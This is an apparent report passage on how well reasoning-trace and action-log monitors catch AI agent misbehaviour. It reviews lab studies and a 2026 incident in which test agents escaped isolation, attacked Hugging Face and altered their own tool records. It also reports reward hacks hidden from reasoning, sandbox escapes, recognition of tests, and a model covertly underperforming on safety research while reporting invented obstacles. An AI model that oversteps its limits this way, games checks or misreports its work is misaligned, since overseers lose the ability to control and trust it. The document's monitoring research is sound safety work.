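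Publishing everything would let developers tune their monitors to the known cases. Independent evaluators who work inside a company could test its monitors on incidents that never become public. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research will have access to OpenAI's monitoring systems and to behaviour those systems have flagged. That should help Apollo estimate how many flags are false, but it would have to search the unflagged runs to learn what the monitors miss.

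The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) recommends developing standards for measuring monitorability and making it a key metric in development and deployment decisions. The Forum is an industry body, so its members could contribute the incidents that such a standard would need. Without those incidents, a developer could meet a required score on hint questions and still not know whether its monitor would catch an attack.

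## What traces add to a record of actions

Sceptics can accept that traces often contain signs of misbehaviour and still call them redundant if the actions would have revealed the misbehaviour anyway. OpenAI and METR have both tested whether traces are redundant by showing monitors the same kind of run with and without the reasoning. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a real case in which investigators had both logs and traces.

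### The same evidence with and without the reasoning

*Monitoring Monitorability* compares an action-only monitor, a trace-only monitor that sees only the reasoning, and an all-messages monitor that sees the whole run. GPT-5 Thinking, set to reason at length, is used for all three monitors, so differences in their scores come from the evidence each one sees. OpenAI generally gives its own monitors the whole run.

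On average across the whole suite, the action-only monitor did only moderately well. The trace-only monitor did much better, even without access to the agent's actions, and the all-messages monitor generally did best. OpenAI found reading the reasoning substantially more effective than reading actions and outputs in almost every setting it studied.

However, the average overstates how much traces add. Eight of the suite's 13 evaluations test whether a monitor can tell what influenced an answer or which method the model used. In seven of those eight, the agent has no tools, so an action-only monitor has only the final answer to read. It is bound to do badly, because a diagnosis, for example, doesn't reveal whether the patient's own opinion influenced it. But its poor results are little evidence of whether a log would reveal an attack on somebody's computer.

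The other five evaluations test whether the agent misbehaved, for instance by sabotaging a codebase. On these, both monitors that read the reasoning caught a high share of the bad runs on average, and false alarms lowered their scores more than misses did. The exception was the tasks with missing information or broken tools, where OpenAI found runs that really were unmonitorable. To misbehave on these tasks, the agent only had to claim falsely that it had done the job, which takes no written reasoning. A log might well be better evidence here, because it would show that the tool calls had failed while the final answer claimed success.

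The gain also depended on the model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was relatively easy to monitor from its actions, but its traces were the least monitorable of all those tested. OpenAI's models may have had an advantage, since all the monitors were OpenAI models too and might read familiar phrasing more easily. Extra evidence does not always help. The researchers saw a few cases during training where text in an agent's final response misled the monitor.

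### Getting more from a trace

Reading the reasoning helps less when the trace is short. Monitorability was so low with short traces that OpenAI doubted anyone could reliably use future systems safely in that condition without much better monitors. But whoever deploys a model usually chooses how long it reasons, so a team can use more computing to get a longer, more informative trace.

A team can also make an agent easier to monitor by choosing a smaller model and letting it reason for longer. A larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its work can stay out of the text. OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute differed by a factor of about 100, then gave each the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and coding. It compared them at settings where they scored equally well on tests of ability. A small model that reasoned at length could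 come close to the ability of a large one that reasoned briefly, and was much easier to monitor. The drawbacks include more computing and a slight loss of ability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The size of the tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once, and one middle-sized model's results were far from the trend in the others. The comparison also ignores the extra time users would wait.

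Developers can recover some information after a run has finished by questioning the model. OpenAI asked models questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" while their earlier reasoning was still available to them, then gave the monitor the new reasoning they wrote in reply. This improved monitorability, especially when the original reasoning was short, and asking several times improved it further. Showing the monitor only the models' answers helped less. The models evidently revealed less in their answers than in their reasoning, which is some of the most direct evidence that a trace can contain information missing from the outputs. OpenAI tried only a few questions and calls the results preliminary. One advantage of the method is that a team can save it for runs that already look suspicious.

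More capable models generally made better monitors when GPT-5 Thinking was the agent, and monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. When the agent was the smaller o4-mini, scores rose faster with extra reasoning if the monitors could read the chain of thought than if they could read only actions and answers.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* also tests whether reinforcement learning gradually makes traces less informative, by following early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max through training. Both became easier to monitor at first and then stayed fairly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through the Codex Max run. The scores mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. The researchers conclude that training at that scale did not materially reduce monitorability, but they had only two runs, and both came before GPT-6 Astra, whose traces are much less monitorable.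 They also trained two models to reason less openly, to test whether their evaluation suite would detect the change. It did, but when the training discouraged only a few topics, the damage appeared in just one of the 13 evaluations, so a developer with a narrower suite could easily have missed it.

### METR's experiment with side tasks

METR's January 2026 experiment is closer to the sceptics' question, because every bad run contained something for a monitor to detect besides an influence on an answer. METR gave each agent a main task and a side task, and the monitor knew only about the main task. The six main tasks included finding a vote count on Wikipedia and completing a machine-learning exercise. The nine side tasks ranged from counting the odd numbers in a short list to installing a software package with a serious security flaw.

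The monitor gave each run a probability that the agent was doing something other than its main task. METR set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 5% of runs with no side task. Fixing this false-alarm rate makes the catch rates comparable.

The average catch rate for GPT-5 rose from 52% without the reasoning to 80% with the raw traces, counting only runs in which the agent completed the side task. METR's opening summary gives a gain of more than 50 percentage points, but the rates in its results section differ by 28 points. The 28-point figure is safer to use because METR reports the two rates behind it.

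At these rates, adding the trace lowers the factor for a clean verdict from about 0.51 (0.48 / 0.95) to about 0.21 (0.20 / 0.95). If one run in ten is bad, a clean verdict lowers the probability that a run is bad from 10% to 5.3% when the monitor sees only actions, and to 2.3% when it also sees the trace. The trace makes less difference to a flag, which raises the probability to 54% without the trace and 64% with it. In this experiment, the trace therefore helped mainly by letting the team put more trust in runs the monitor had passed.

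The trace made much less difference when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the agent. One possible reason is that METR had only summaries of Claude's reasoning, which may have left out what the monitors needed. Another is that the monitors already caught Claude very often from its actions alone, which left little room for improvement. METR could not tell which explanation was right. Someone with the raw traces could find out by giving one monitor both the raw and summarised traces from the same runs.

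The experiment was small, and its agents were following instructions when they did the side tasks, so, as with METR's clues, the gain could be smaller for misbehaviour that nobody requested. Some of the side tasks were also puzzles that an agent could solve almost entirely in its reasoning, leaving little more than a short answer in the action record. An agent that breaks into a computer, by contrast, has to send it commands, which the action record would show. As in OpenAI's study, the monitors that read GPT-5's reasoning were all OpenAI models, at the company's request.

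### What the logs showed before the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software through a specified flaw. The agents should have had no access to the internet or to one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them communicated through an internal store of software packages, and that about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

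Ordinary security tools had raised the alarm well before this. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an alert on 27 June about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. On 5 July, after heavy traffic crashed the store, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline, fixed the weaknesses they had found and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

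Another alert on 19 July, about unusual account activity, led to the investigation that ended the tests. By then Hugging Face had discovered and disclosed the break-in. OpenAI connected its tests to the break-in on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials, and its own records contained the address of OpenAI's package store.

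None of these discoveries required a chain of thought, so the incident supports the sceptics on detection. The problem was how people responded to the alerts. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. More evidence may not help a team that correctly identifies the source of an alert and then lets the agents continue.

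Trace monitoring does not seem to have covered these runs, so we cannot conclude that it failed. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but had concentrated on the coding agents its staff used rather than on research work such as ExploitGym. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. Yet in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board or understand its significance. The agents had written down their reasoning, but OpenAI did not search it systematically until after the attack.

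### Why the agents attacked

The logs show what the agents did, but some of it looks senseless. Within hours of setting up their main message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers the test required. They could have submitted these answers and received full marks, but instead they spent days on increasingly ambitious attacks.

Wijk and colleagues, two of whom work for METR and one for Redwood Research, found an explanation during six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 raw traces and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. The agents believed that a grader would check how they had obtained an answer and fail them if they had cheated, but OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents hoped that material on Hugging Face would show them how the grader worked. Their reasoning also shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined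 because they thought it would be useful and wanted to help the other agents.

The message board supplied much of that account, which a network log could not have done. The agents discussed the supposed grader with each other there, and those messages are actions that a monitor could read without access to the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Anyone with those figures could suspect that impossible tasks had driven the agents to cheat. The traces probably added most on matters the agents had less reason to discuss, such as whether they knew they were doing wrong. An agent working alone would have left no such messages, so its trace would matter much more.

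Even with the traces, the investigators gave different accounts of the motive. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to understand the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Keeping solutions off the internet might remove the temptation if the agents wanted solutions, but telling them how the grading works might help more if they wanted to learn about the grader.

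To help decide between the two, a team could repeat the test and tell the agents in advance that nobody will check how they obtained their answers. If the agents then stopped attacking other systems, their belief about the grader would look like a real cause of the attacks and not just something they wrote. But OpenAI withdrew the model behind most of the attack, even from its own researchers, so the experiment would be hard to run on the same agents.

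OpenAI also searched records from the model's training and found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common over runs that contributed to the model. Serious unauthorised communication between agents had also risen sharply. These findings suggest where the behaviour came from, which a log of the attack could not show. However, the reviews covered actions and final outputs as well as reasoning, so they do not show how much the traces contributed.

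### How far investigators could trust either record

The case for logs assumes that an agent's honesty does not affect the record of its actions. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had altered the recorded tool use in about 7% of the transcripts they examined. All the alterations they saw were small tests and easy to spot. They saw no sign of agents trying to alter their chains of thought, where the agents sometimes discussed the tests, so the traces could help investigators check the actions. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Wijk and colleagues and OpenAI may be describing different records.

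Another difficulty was that many traces were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, even though it was one of the two models involved in the attack. It overlooked large amounts of data and reported nonexistent differences between datasets. A search for altered tool records missed several cases. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about, and once described a plainly deceptive act without making the deception clear.

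Greenblatt called this AI analysis "often missing key details, wrong, overconfidant, or really hard to understand". Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) takes his remark as a sign that trace monitoring may not be a very effective defence. That goes further than the evidence, because reconstructing a three-day attack by hundreds of agents is much harder than deciding whether one passage contains a plan to break into a computer. The AI analysts also read the message board and the tool calls, so their mistakes are a reason to doubt AI monitors in general, including those that read only actions.

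Outsiders can't easily check any of these interpretations. OpenAI allowed the investigators to publish only thirty verbatim snippets of reasoning, and they had to paraphrase the rest. OpenAI's own report contains essentially no verbatim reasoning, which *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticizes.

### Whether reading the traces would have given a warning

An agent usually writes its reasoning before it acts, so a trace can give early warning of a harmful act, which is the benefit a log seems least able to match. The replay described earlier seems to support this, since OpenAI claims that its new monitoring system would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. Some sceptics argue that a model can settle on a harmful act before it writes anything, in which case the trace would give no warning.

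However, the system reads tool use as well as reasoning, so the claim doesn't show that the reasoning was necessary. OpenAI also tested a separate safeguard, in which a model reviews risky tool calls before they run. In preliminary experiments, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried. If it can do this from the tool calls alone, a team may be able to stop an attack in time without reading any reasoning. METR and Redwood could not examine such claims because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards.

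The alert of 27 June also came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, much earlier than the warning OpenAI claims for its new system. Perhaps the staff on call would have stopped the run if they had seen the agents' plans next to the report of network scanning, because an explicit plan is harder to dismiss as a side effect of a cyber test. This is a guess, and OpenAI does not say in its account what evidence would have changed the staff's minds.

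The evidence that traces help is strongest for detection, where OpenAI and METR both measured how much access to the reasoning helped a monitor. But those tests were staged, and ordinary security tools detected the real attack. Investigators did get an account of the agents' motives from the traces, but nobody has tested whether it is correct. The evidence for earlier warnings is weakest, because it is one company's estimate, made after the event, for a monitor that reads everything.

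OpenAI has the records to run a better test. It could replay the July runs, mixed with many harmless ones, through the same monitor twice, first with the reasoning hidden and then with it shown. If both versions were set to the same false-alarm rate, the difference in catch rates would measure how much the traces add to detection. Comparing how long before the first harmful action each version raised an alert would show whether the traces give earlier warning. To test explanations, OpenAI could give one team of investigators the logs and the message board, give another team the traces as well, and see whose account better predicts what similar agents do when the suspected cause is removed. One round of these tests would not establish how much traces add for later models, since AISI finds that monitoring actions alone is also becoming less effective.

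## Whether a measurement holds when the model or the setting changes

METR's monitors were much better at noticing side tasks when they saw GPT-5's traces, but in a later test by AISI, a monitor did much worse when it saw the trace. That monitor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reviewed simulated runs in which its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, had committed a violation. It missed the violation in 19% of these runs when it saw only the record of actions, but in 51% when it also saw the complete reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), a Brazilian news report.

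Adding the trace cut the monitor's catch rate from 81% to 49% in AISI's comparison. If the false-alarm rate was 5% both times, a clean verdict would multiply the odds of a violation by 0.20 without the trace and by 0.54 with it. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of runs AISI compared or explain why the monitor did worse. The reasoning may have contained plausible excuses that the monitor accepted. AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process complete reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, so AISI could not compare the result with another developer's monitor during that period.

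METR and AISI used different agents, monitors and tasks, so we can't tell which difference reversed the effect. But a team that measured a benefit from traces with GPT-5 and assumed it would hold for this newer pair of models would have trusted its clean verdicts far too much.

### Harder problems without written working

AISI measures no-CoT capability with mathematics problems that a model must answer without writing any working. It rates each problem's difficulty by the time a strong competition student would probably need. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Ifeng, gives the results AISI published on 2 December. GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take such a student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved problems estimated to take the student only about 6 minutes.

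The necessity argument makes a clean trace reassuring only about misbehaviour that a model cannot work out without writing down its reasoning. An evaluator who had trusted clean traces on tasks of ten or twenty minutes would have lost that reason for trust when Astra replaced an earlier model. But nobody knows how to convert minutes of competition mathematics into minutes of planning a fraud, so the result does not give a new limit for any particular kind of misbehaviour.

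The size of the jump is also uncertain. Astra's system card reported an earlier estimate by AISI and warned that it might be too high, because some of the problems could have been in the model's training data. AISI also had little time for the test. Even if the true figure were 20 minutes, it would be more than three times the previous best.

OpenAI looked for the causes in its study of 10 November and found that no-CoT capability improves as a base model's perplexity falls. A base model has been pretrained but not trained further, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that its predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely tokens.

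OpenAI has since published the perplexity of its own base models. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later, and then improved greatly from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2. The models that OpenAI studied in *Monitoring Monitorability*, such as o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, came from the period of little change. Their traces may have stayed monitorable partly because pretraining was hardly improving at the time, in which case those results were never a good guide to later models. The published curve is uncertain, since OpenAI tested on only a small amount of text and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from the way OpenAI measured perplexity.

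Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks consisted only of tool calls, even at the highest reasoning settings, so a trace-only monitor would have had no reasoning to check. On more complicated problems, however, OpenAI said at the launch that Astra could not yet consistently obscure its methods, as Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*. That fits the necessity argument, but Bürger and colleagues found that monitoring can fail even when a model needs its chain of thought, so a hard task does not guarantee that monitoring will work.

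### Control over what the trace contains

In March 2026, the evidence on whether models can control their chains of thought (CoT) looked reassuring. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a suite of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark with an instruction about how to reason, such as writing only in lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. A model's score is the share of its traces that follow the instruction.

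The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Their traces often included a remark that they were breaking the instruction, and they then kept breaking it, so they had not misunderstood what OpenAI wanted. Telling a model that somebody was monitoring its reasoning raised the score only slightly. OpenAI took this as a sign that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning from a monitor.

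Astra followed such instructions far more often than the two models before it. Financial Express reports that, for traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed them 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. These three figures are comparable with each other, but not directly with the March scores, which covered traces of all lengths.

AISI found the same trend when it asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI limits the finding to models explicitly told to omit something, and Ifeng notes that it has no figures on how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

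The March results were reassuring partly because of which models OpenAI had tested. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and the Qwen family, but none from Google. Cheng (2026) writes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro turned out to have more control over its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew because CoT-Control did not exist when Google released the model. If he is right, the low range was already out of date when it appeared, because it covered only part of the field.

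OpenAI's account of the causes has also changed. In the March study, reinforcement learning seemed to help, reducing the controllability score of one open model, a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 trained on mathematics, by more than a factor of ten. The November study found that reinforcement learning can increase controllability, as can training on data generated by other models. Both results could be correct. Training that rewards only the right answer to a mathematics problem gives a model little practice at following instructions, while the training of a commercial agent probably includes a lot of it. The March result came from one small model and one kind of training, so applying it to reinforcement learning in general would have been a mistake.

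OpenAI wrote in March that it did not know why controllability was low or whether it would stay low. It described the test as an early warning and promised to report the score in future system cards, starting with GPT-5.4 Thinking. The warning worked in the sense that the published figures showed Astra's rise when the model came out.

A higher score is a reason to measure the monitor again, but a team can't use it to predict how many more bad runs the monitor will miss. A model might be good at writing in lowercase and still be bad at leaving a theft out of its plans. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI's November study includes tests in which models with more control over their traces were no more successful at avoiding monitoring.

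### Changes in training and architecture

Google DeepMind has acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its earlier models, Ifeng reports. Argon's safety card also contains some of the clearest evidence on how training can change a trace. In a passage that Cheng quotes, DeepMind analyses a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the model's reasoning. The share of the model's reward hacks that its reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end.

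The model was still cheating. Over the run, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in its solutions, while words associated with hacking became 61% less common in its reasoning. DeepMind compared this with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible during training, and that model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. Reinforcement learning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

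For a rough calculation from these figures, suppose a trace monitor catches every hack that the model writes about and none of the silent ones. Its catch rate would fall from 88.8% at the start of the run to 63.6% at the end. With a 5% false-alarm rate, a clean verdict would multiply the odds of a hack by 0.12 at the start and by 0.38 at the end. A team that measured its monitor on the early model and used the result for the later one would underestimate the odds of an undetected hack by a factor of about three.

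The accidental grading of reasoning described earlier seems to have done much less damage. However, OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it expects that enough pressure of this kind would eventually degrade monitorability. The amount of pressure probably matters, so an outsider who knows only that a developer graded some reasoning in training can't tell how well an earlier measurement still holds.

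OpenAI attributes most of Astra's lost monitorability to a jump in intelligence, and blames neither direct pressure on the reasoning nor the model's architecture. A developer can stop grading traces or drop an architecture, but it is unlikely to stop making its models more capable. If OpenAI's explanation is right, each new generation of models should make old measurements less reliable even when the developer has made no mistake. OpenAI concluded in November that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as it makes them more intelligent.

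The same study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without a chain of thought, so architecture still matters in principle. There is still little evidence on looped models, which run the same layers repeatedly. In October 2026, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang published mixed results for one small looped model. Their results suggest that repeating a layer does not make a trace useless, but we can't tell from a model that small what the same design would do at the scale of Astra.

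Training can also make traces more informative. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a trace for its mutual information with the model's output. Mutual information measures how much reading the trace reduces uncertainty about the output. It is zero if the trace would fit any answer equally well.

The method needs no monitor and no examples of bad behaviour, so the model does not learn to satisfy a particular monitor. Bakker, Anwar and two colleagues tested it on three models whose traces had been deliberately degraded in different ways, including by training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses from models that had not been degraded. The results do not establish whether the method would work on a frontier agent. A trace can help predict what an agent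 will do and still contain the wrong reason for it, so the method could help a monitor detect plans to edit a test file without helping an investigator learn the motive. Still, a team whose tests found traces nearly worthless for monitoring has a reason to test again when a new model arrives.

### Misbehaviour that nobody had measured

A new model can also misbehave in ways for which a team has no catch rate. OpenAI's researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused. To check this impression, they gave it matched coding tasks described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the capabilities versions, according to the OpenAI report quoted in *GPT-6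 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*.

In most of the original sessions, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. GPT-5.6 Sol had not underperformed in this way. Excellent error rates for detecting test tampering and unauthorised network access would not have revealed the problem, because nobody had thought to plant a test violation in which the agent did its job badly.

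Marcus Williams of OpenAI says there is no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thinks it more likely that the model treats such tasks as suspicious and underperforms instead of refusing openly. The gap grew by half when Astra was told to be careful, which is consistent with his explanation. Either way, work that is slightly worse than it should be gives a monitor little to flag in the trace or the actions.

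Silent failures also make apparent improvements harder to interpret. Financial Express reports that Astra produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. Astra may have committed fewer violations, or the monitors may have missed a larger share of them. If they caught 80% of Sol's serious violations but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would halve even if both models behaved the same way. Such a large fall in the catch rate seems unlikely because OpenAI's monitors read actions as well as reasoning, but the flag count alone cannot rule it out.

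Records of actions, like reasoning traces, can lose value as models change. AISI asked models to get out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, code-named DERWENT, whose developer AISI did not name, reached 32%.

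These percentages leave out runs in which the model refused, and Ifeng reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs. It therefore escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was also testing a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, so the result is a poor estimate of what a customer would see. But it does mean that a catch rate for actions can go out of date, just as one for traces can. OpenAI's own tests of Astra, however, found that action-only monitors did better than they had with earlier models.

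### Tests that the model recognises

An error rate from staged runs is useful only if the agent behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. In one of AISI's pre-deployment tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought. According to Ifeng, OpenAI has found that agents write noticeably less reasoning once they know they are being monitored.

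Models seem to suspect a test much less often during real work. Exame describes a study in which OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected a test. Depending on the model, the rate ranged from 57% to 83.7% in one test and from 4.6% to 23.5% in the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of Codex, its coding agent. These figures count only suspicions that the models wrote down, so actual awareness could be higher in both settings.

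The difference breaks the step from test to deployment because a measured catch rate is an average over two kinds of run. If a is the share of bad runs in which the agent suspects a test, the average is

catch rate = a × (catch rate when suspicious) + (1 − a) × (catch rate when not)

Suppose the stationery firm's agent writes less when it is suspicious, so the monitor catches 60% of violations in those runs and 90% in the others. If the agent is suspicious in 80% of the bad runs in a test, the firm will measure a catch rate of 66%. If it is suspicious in only 15% of the bad runs in ordinary work, the true rate there is about 86%, so the test is too pessimistic. The test would be too optimistic if a suspicious agent were more open about its plans, perhaps because it thought the test rewarded candour.

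The base rate of misbehaviour can also change between tests and real work. If an agent behaves well whenever it suspects a test, misbehaviour will look rarer than it is, and the firm will start from odds that are too low, even if its monitor is good. Agents can also behave worse in tests, as the metagaming models did when they respected warnings less often there than in real work. OpenAI suggests that the models' beliefs about the test's purpose partly explain that gap.

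AISI met this difficulty when Astra attacked software suppliers in a simulation. The model completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, and in its reasoning, it sometimes wrote that a reply to its request for permission was probably automated. It may have attacked because it thought nothing was real. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that AISI named this awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results. AISI still considered it possible that Astra could attempt this outside a simulation, partly because agents had attacked real systems in earlier incidents.

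A low rate of misbehaviour is just as hard to interpret. In a different AISI experiment, models took over research in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, while Opus 4.7 never did. Opus 4.7 may have been better behaved, but AISI advises caution about the results because models increasingly recognise evaluations.

Repeating the same test on each new model does not solve the problem. More capable models are better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and invented data, so a newer model may recognise a test environment as artificial when its predecessor did not. Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra showed. If the stationery firm ran the same seeded tasks on both models and saw less tampering from the newer one, it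 would not know whether that agent was more honest or had recognised the tasks as a test.

OpenAI has tried to make its tests more realistic by having models continue real, de-identified conversations. But when a task involves tools, another model has to simulate the tools' responses, and OpenAI says mistakes in the simulation can reveal that the conversation is a test.

A test still has some value when the model recognises it as a test. In OpenAI's study, the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. A team could therefore use such a test to choose between two agents, without assuming that their error rates in deployment would match those in the test.

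### What AISI's experts disagree about

Taylor and colleagues at AISI found that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They still consider monitoring useful where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or needs long reasoning. Their sandbox experiment supports this, because the monitor detected almost every escape that required the most complex actions. OpenAI's tests of Astra also support it. When Astra tried to solve a hidden mathematics problem alongside its main task, a monitor given the whole run and told to look for such problems always detected the extra work.

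According to Ifeng, OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, though their reasoning remained transparent in these cases. But AISI sees no sign that the wider trends will reverse on their own.

How quickly these changes will continue is a matter of judgement. *Loss of Oversight*, published in May 2026, before Astra, draws on interviews by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues at AISI with 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-profit organisations and universities. The experts disagreed about whether architectures that reason without text will replace today's models. If that happens, error rates measured on written reasoning will no longer apply; otherwise, the decline may be gradual enough for teams to keep measuring it.

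The experts also disagreed about how far models will think in concepts that people do not have, and how much this would matter. If they do, a monitor might read every word of a trace and still misunderstand it. This could be harder to notice than a shorter trace, because the monitor would keep returning confident verdicts. To discover that those verdicts had become unreliable, a team would need to test the monitor on runs independently confirmed to be bad.

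Another dispute concerned honeypots, staged opportunities to misbehave that a model is supposed to believe are real. Some experts doubt that they provide meaningful evidence. This doubt grows as models recognise such tests more often, and the results for Mythos 5.2 came seven months after the report. Honeypots remain difficult to replace because it is unacceptable to wait for an agent to commit a real crime in order to measure how often misbehaviour is caught.

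The experts were divided on whether training a model to be easier to oversee would carry over to deployment. The model might learn to write informative traces only in situations that resemble training. Many still thought that, with enough effort, such training could become a main support for oversight as the necessity argument weakens. Bakker and Anwar's method is an early attempt at such training, but their results do not settle the dispute because they did not test a model that had a reason to behave differently in training than in deployment.

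Jordan Taylor, who led the work, gave a personal opinion alongside the report. He thought oversight was "pretty decent" at the time and that people could usually catch AIs that deliberately did bad things. But he suspected this was the easy version of the problem, mainly because models would become better at subverting oversight and more aware of their situation. Events in the following months are largely consistent with both views.

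### Which changes should void a measurement

When the base model changes, the team should discard its old estimate of how much a clean verdict from the monitor shifts the odds that the agent is safe, even if the developer presents the release as a small improvement. The new model may be able to do without written reasoning what its predecessor had to write out, and nobody outside the company can tell from the version number. Until the team has measured the monitor again, a clean trace should not change those odds.

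The same applies when a developer discloses that training rewarded or penalised the content of the reasoning, or that a new design lets the model do more computation per token. DeepMind's small training run shows how much the share of silent cheating can change within a single run. A large rise in a published controllability score is weaker evidence, but it justifies measuring again before anyone relies on clean traces for a serious decision.

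A team can make its own measurements out of date by changing its setup. If the stationery firm cuts its agent's reasoning allowance to save money, or starts receiving summaries instead of raw traces, its monitor has less to read and the old catch rate no longer applies. If the team replaces the monitor, neither of the old error rates applies, even if the new model is more capable. A team that upgraded to GPT-6.2 Astra and gave it the complete reasoning could have missed half of the violations. Giving the agent new permissions also matters, because a theft that once required a long plan may now take one instruction.

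A measurement can also turn out to be unreliable even though the agent hasn't changed. The team may discover that the agent recognised most of the seeded runs as tests, which means the catch rate from those runs was never a good estimate for ordinary work. The team may still use the results to compare agents that were about equally likely to suspect a test.

The weight given to an explicit admission should stay accurate for longer, because it depends largely on how rarely admissions appear in harmless runs, which the team can keep checking on everyday traffic. Admissions may appear in fewer of a new model's bad runs, which would lower the factor. In the earlier example, an explicit plan multiplied the odds by 200. If such plans appeared only a quarter as often in a new model's bad runs, the factor would still be 50. A change in the agent's work could distort the factor more than a change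 in the model. If the firm started using the agent for fraud-awareness exercises, harmless runs might contain plans to embezzle every day, and the old factor would be far too high even though the agent and the monitor hadn't changed.

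## Calibrating trust on a team's own tasks

The stationery firm could learn a useful amount about its monitor from sixty runs it knows to be bad and a thousand it knows to be harmless. Most of the work is determining which runs are bad without relying on the monitor or the trace.

### Deciding what counts as bad

The firm needs a definition precise enough for two people to sort the same runs the same way. A person or a simple program can check "the agent changed a file in the test folder after the developer told it not to", but "the agent cheated" is too vague.

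Some misbehaviour is harder to define. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, by the research group Transluce, examines how often coding agents oversold their work or weakened the checks on it. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote a rubric with a definition, steps for reaching a verdict and worked examples of what did and did not count. An agent that reported passing tests it had never run counted as overselling, even if it corrected itself later, but an honest misreading of a log could not count as a severe case. The researchers tried the rubric on 100 random sessions, read the ones that a judge model rated severe, and revised the rubric. The judge could also mark a session as a "tough call". If a team's results change a lot when it leaves out the tough calls, its definition needs more work.

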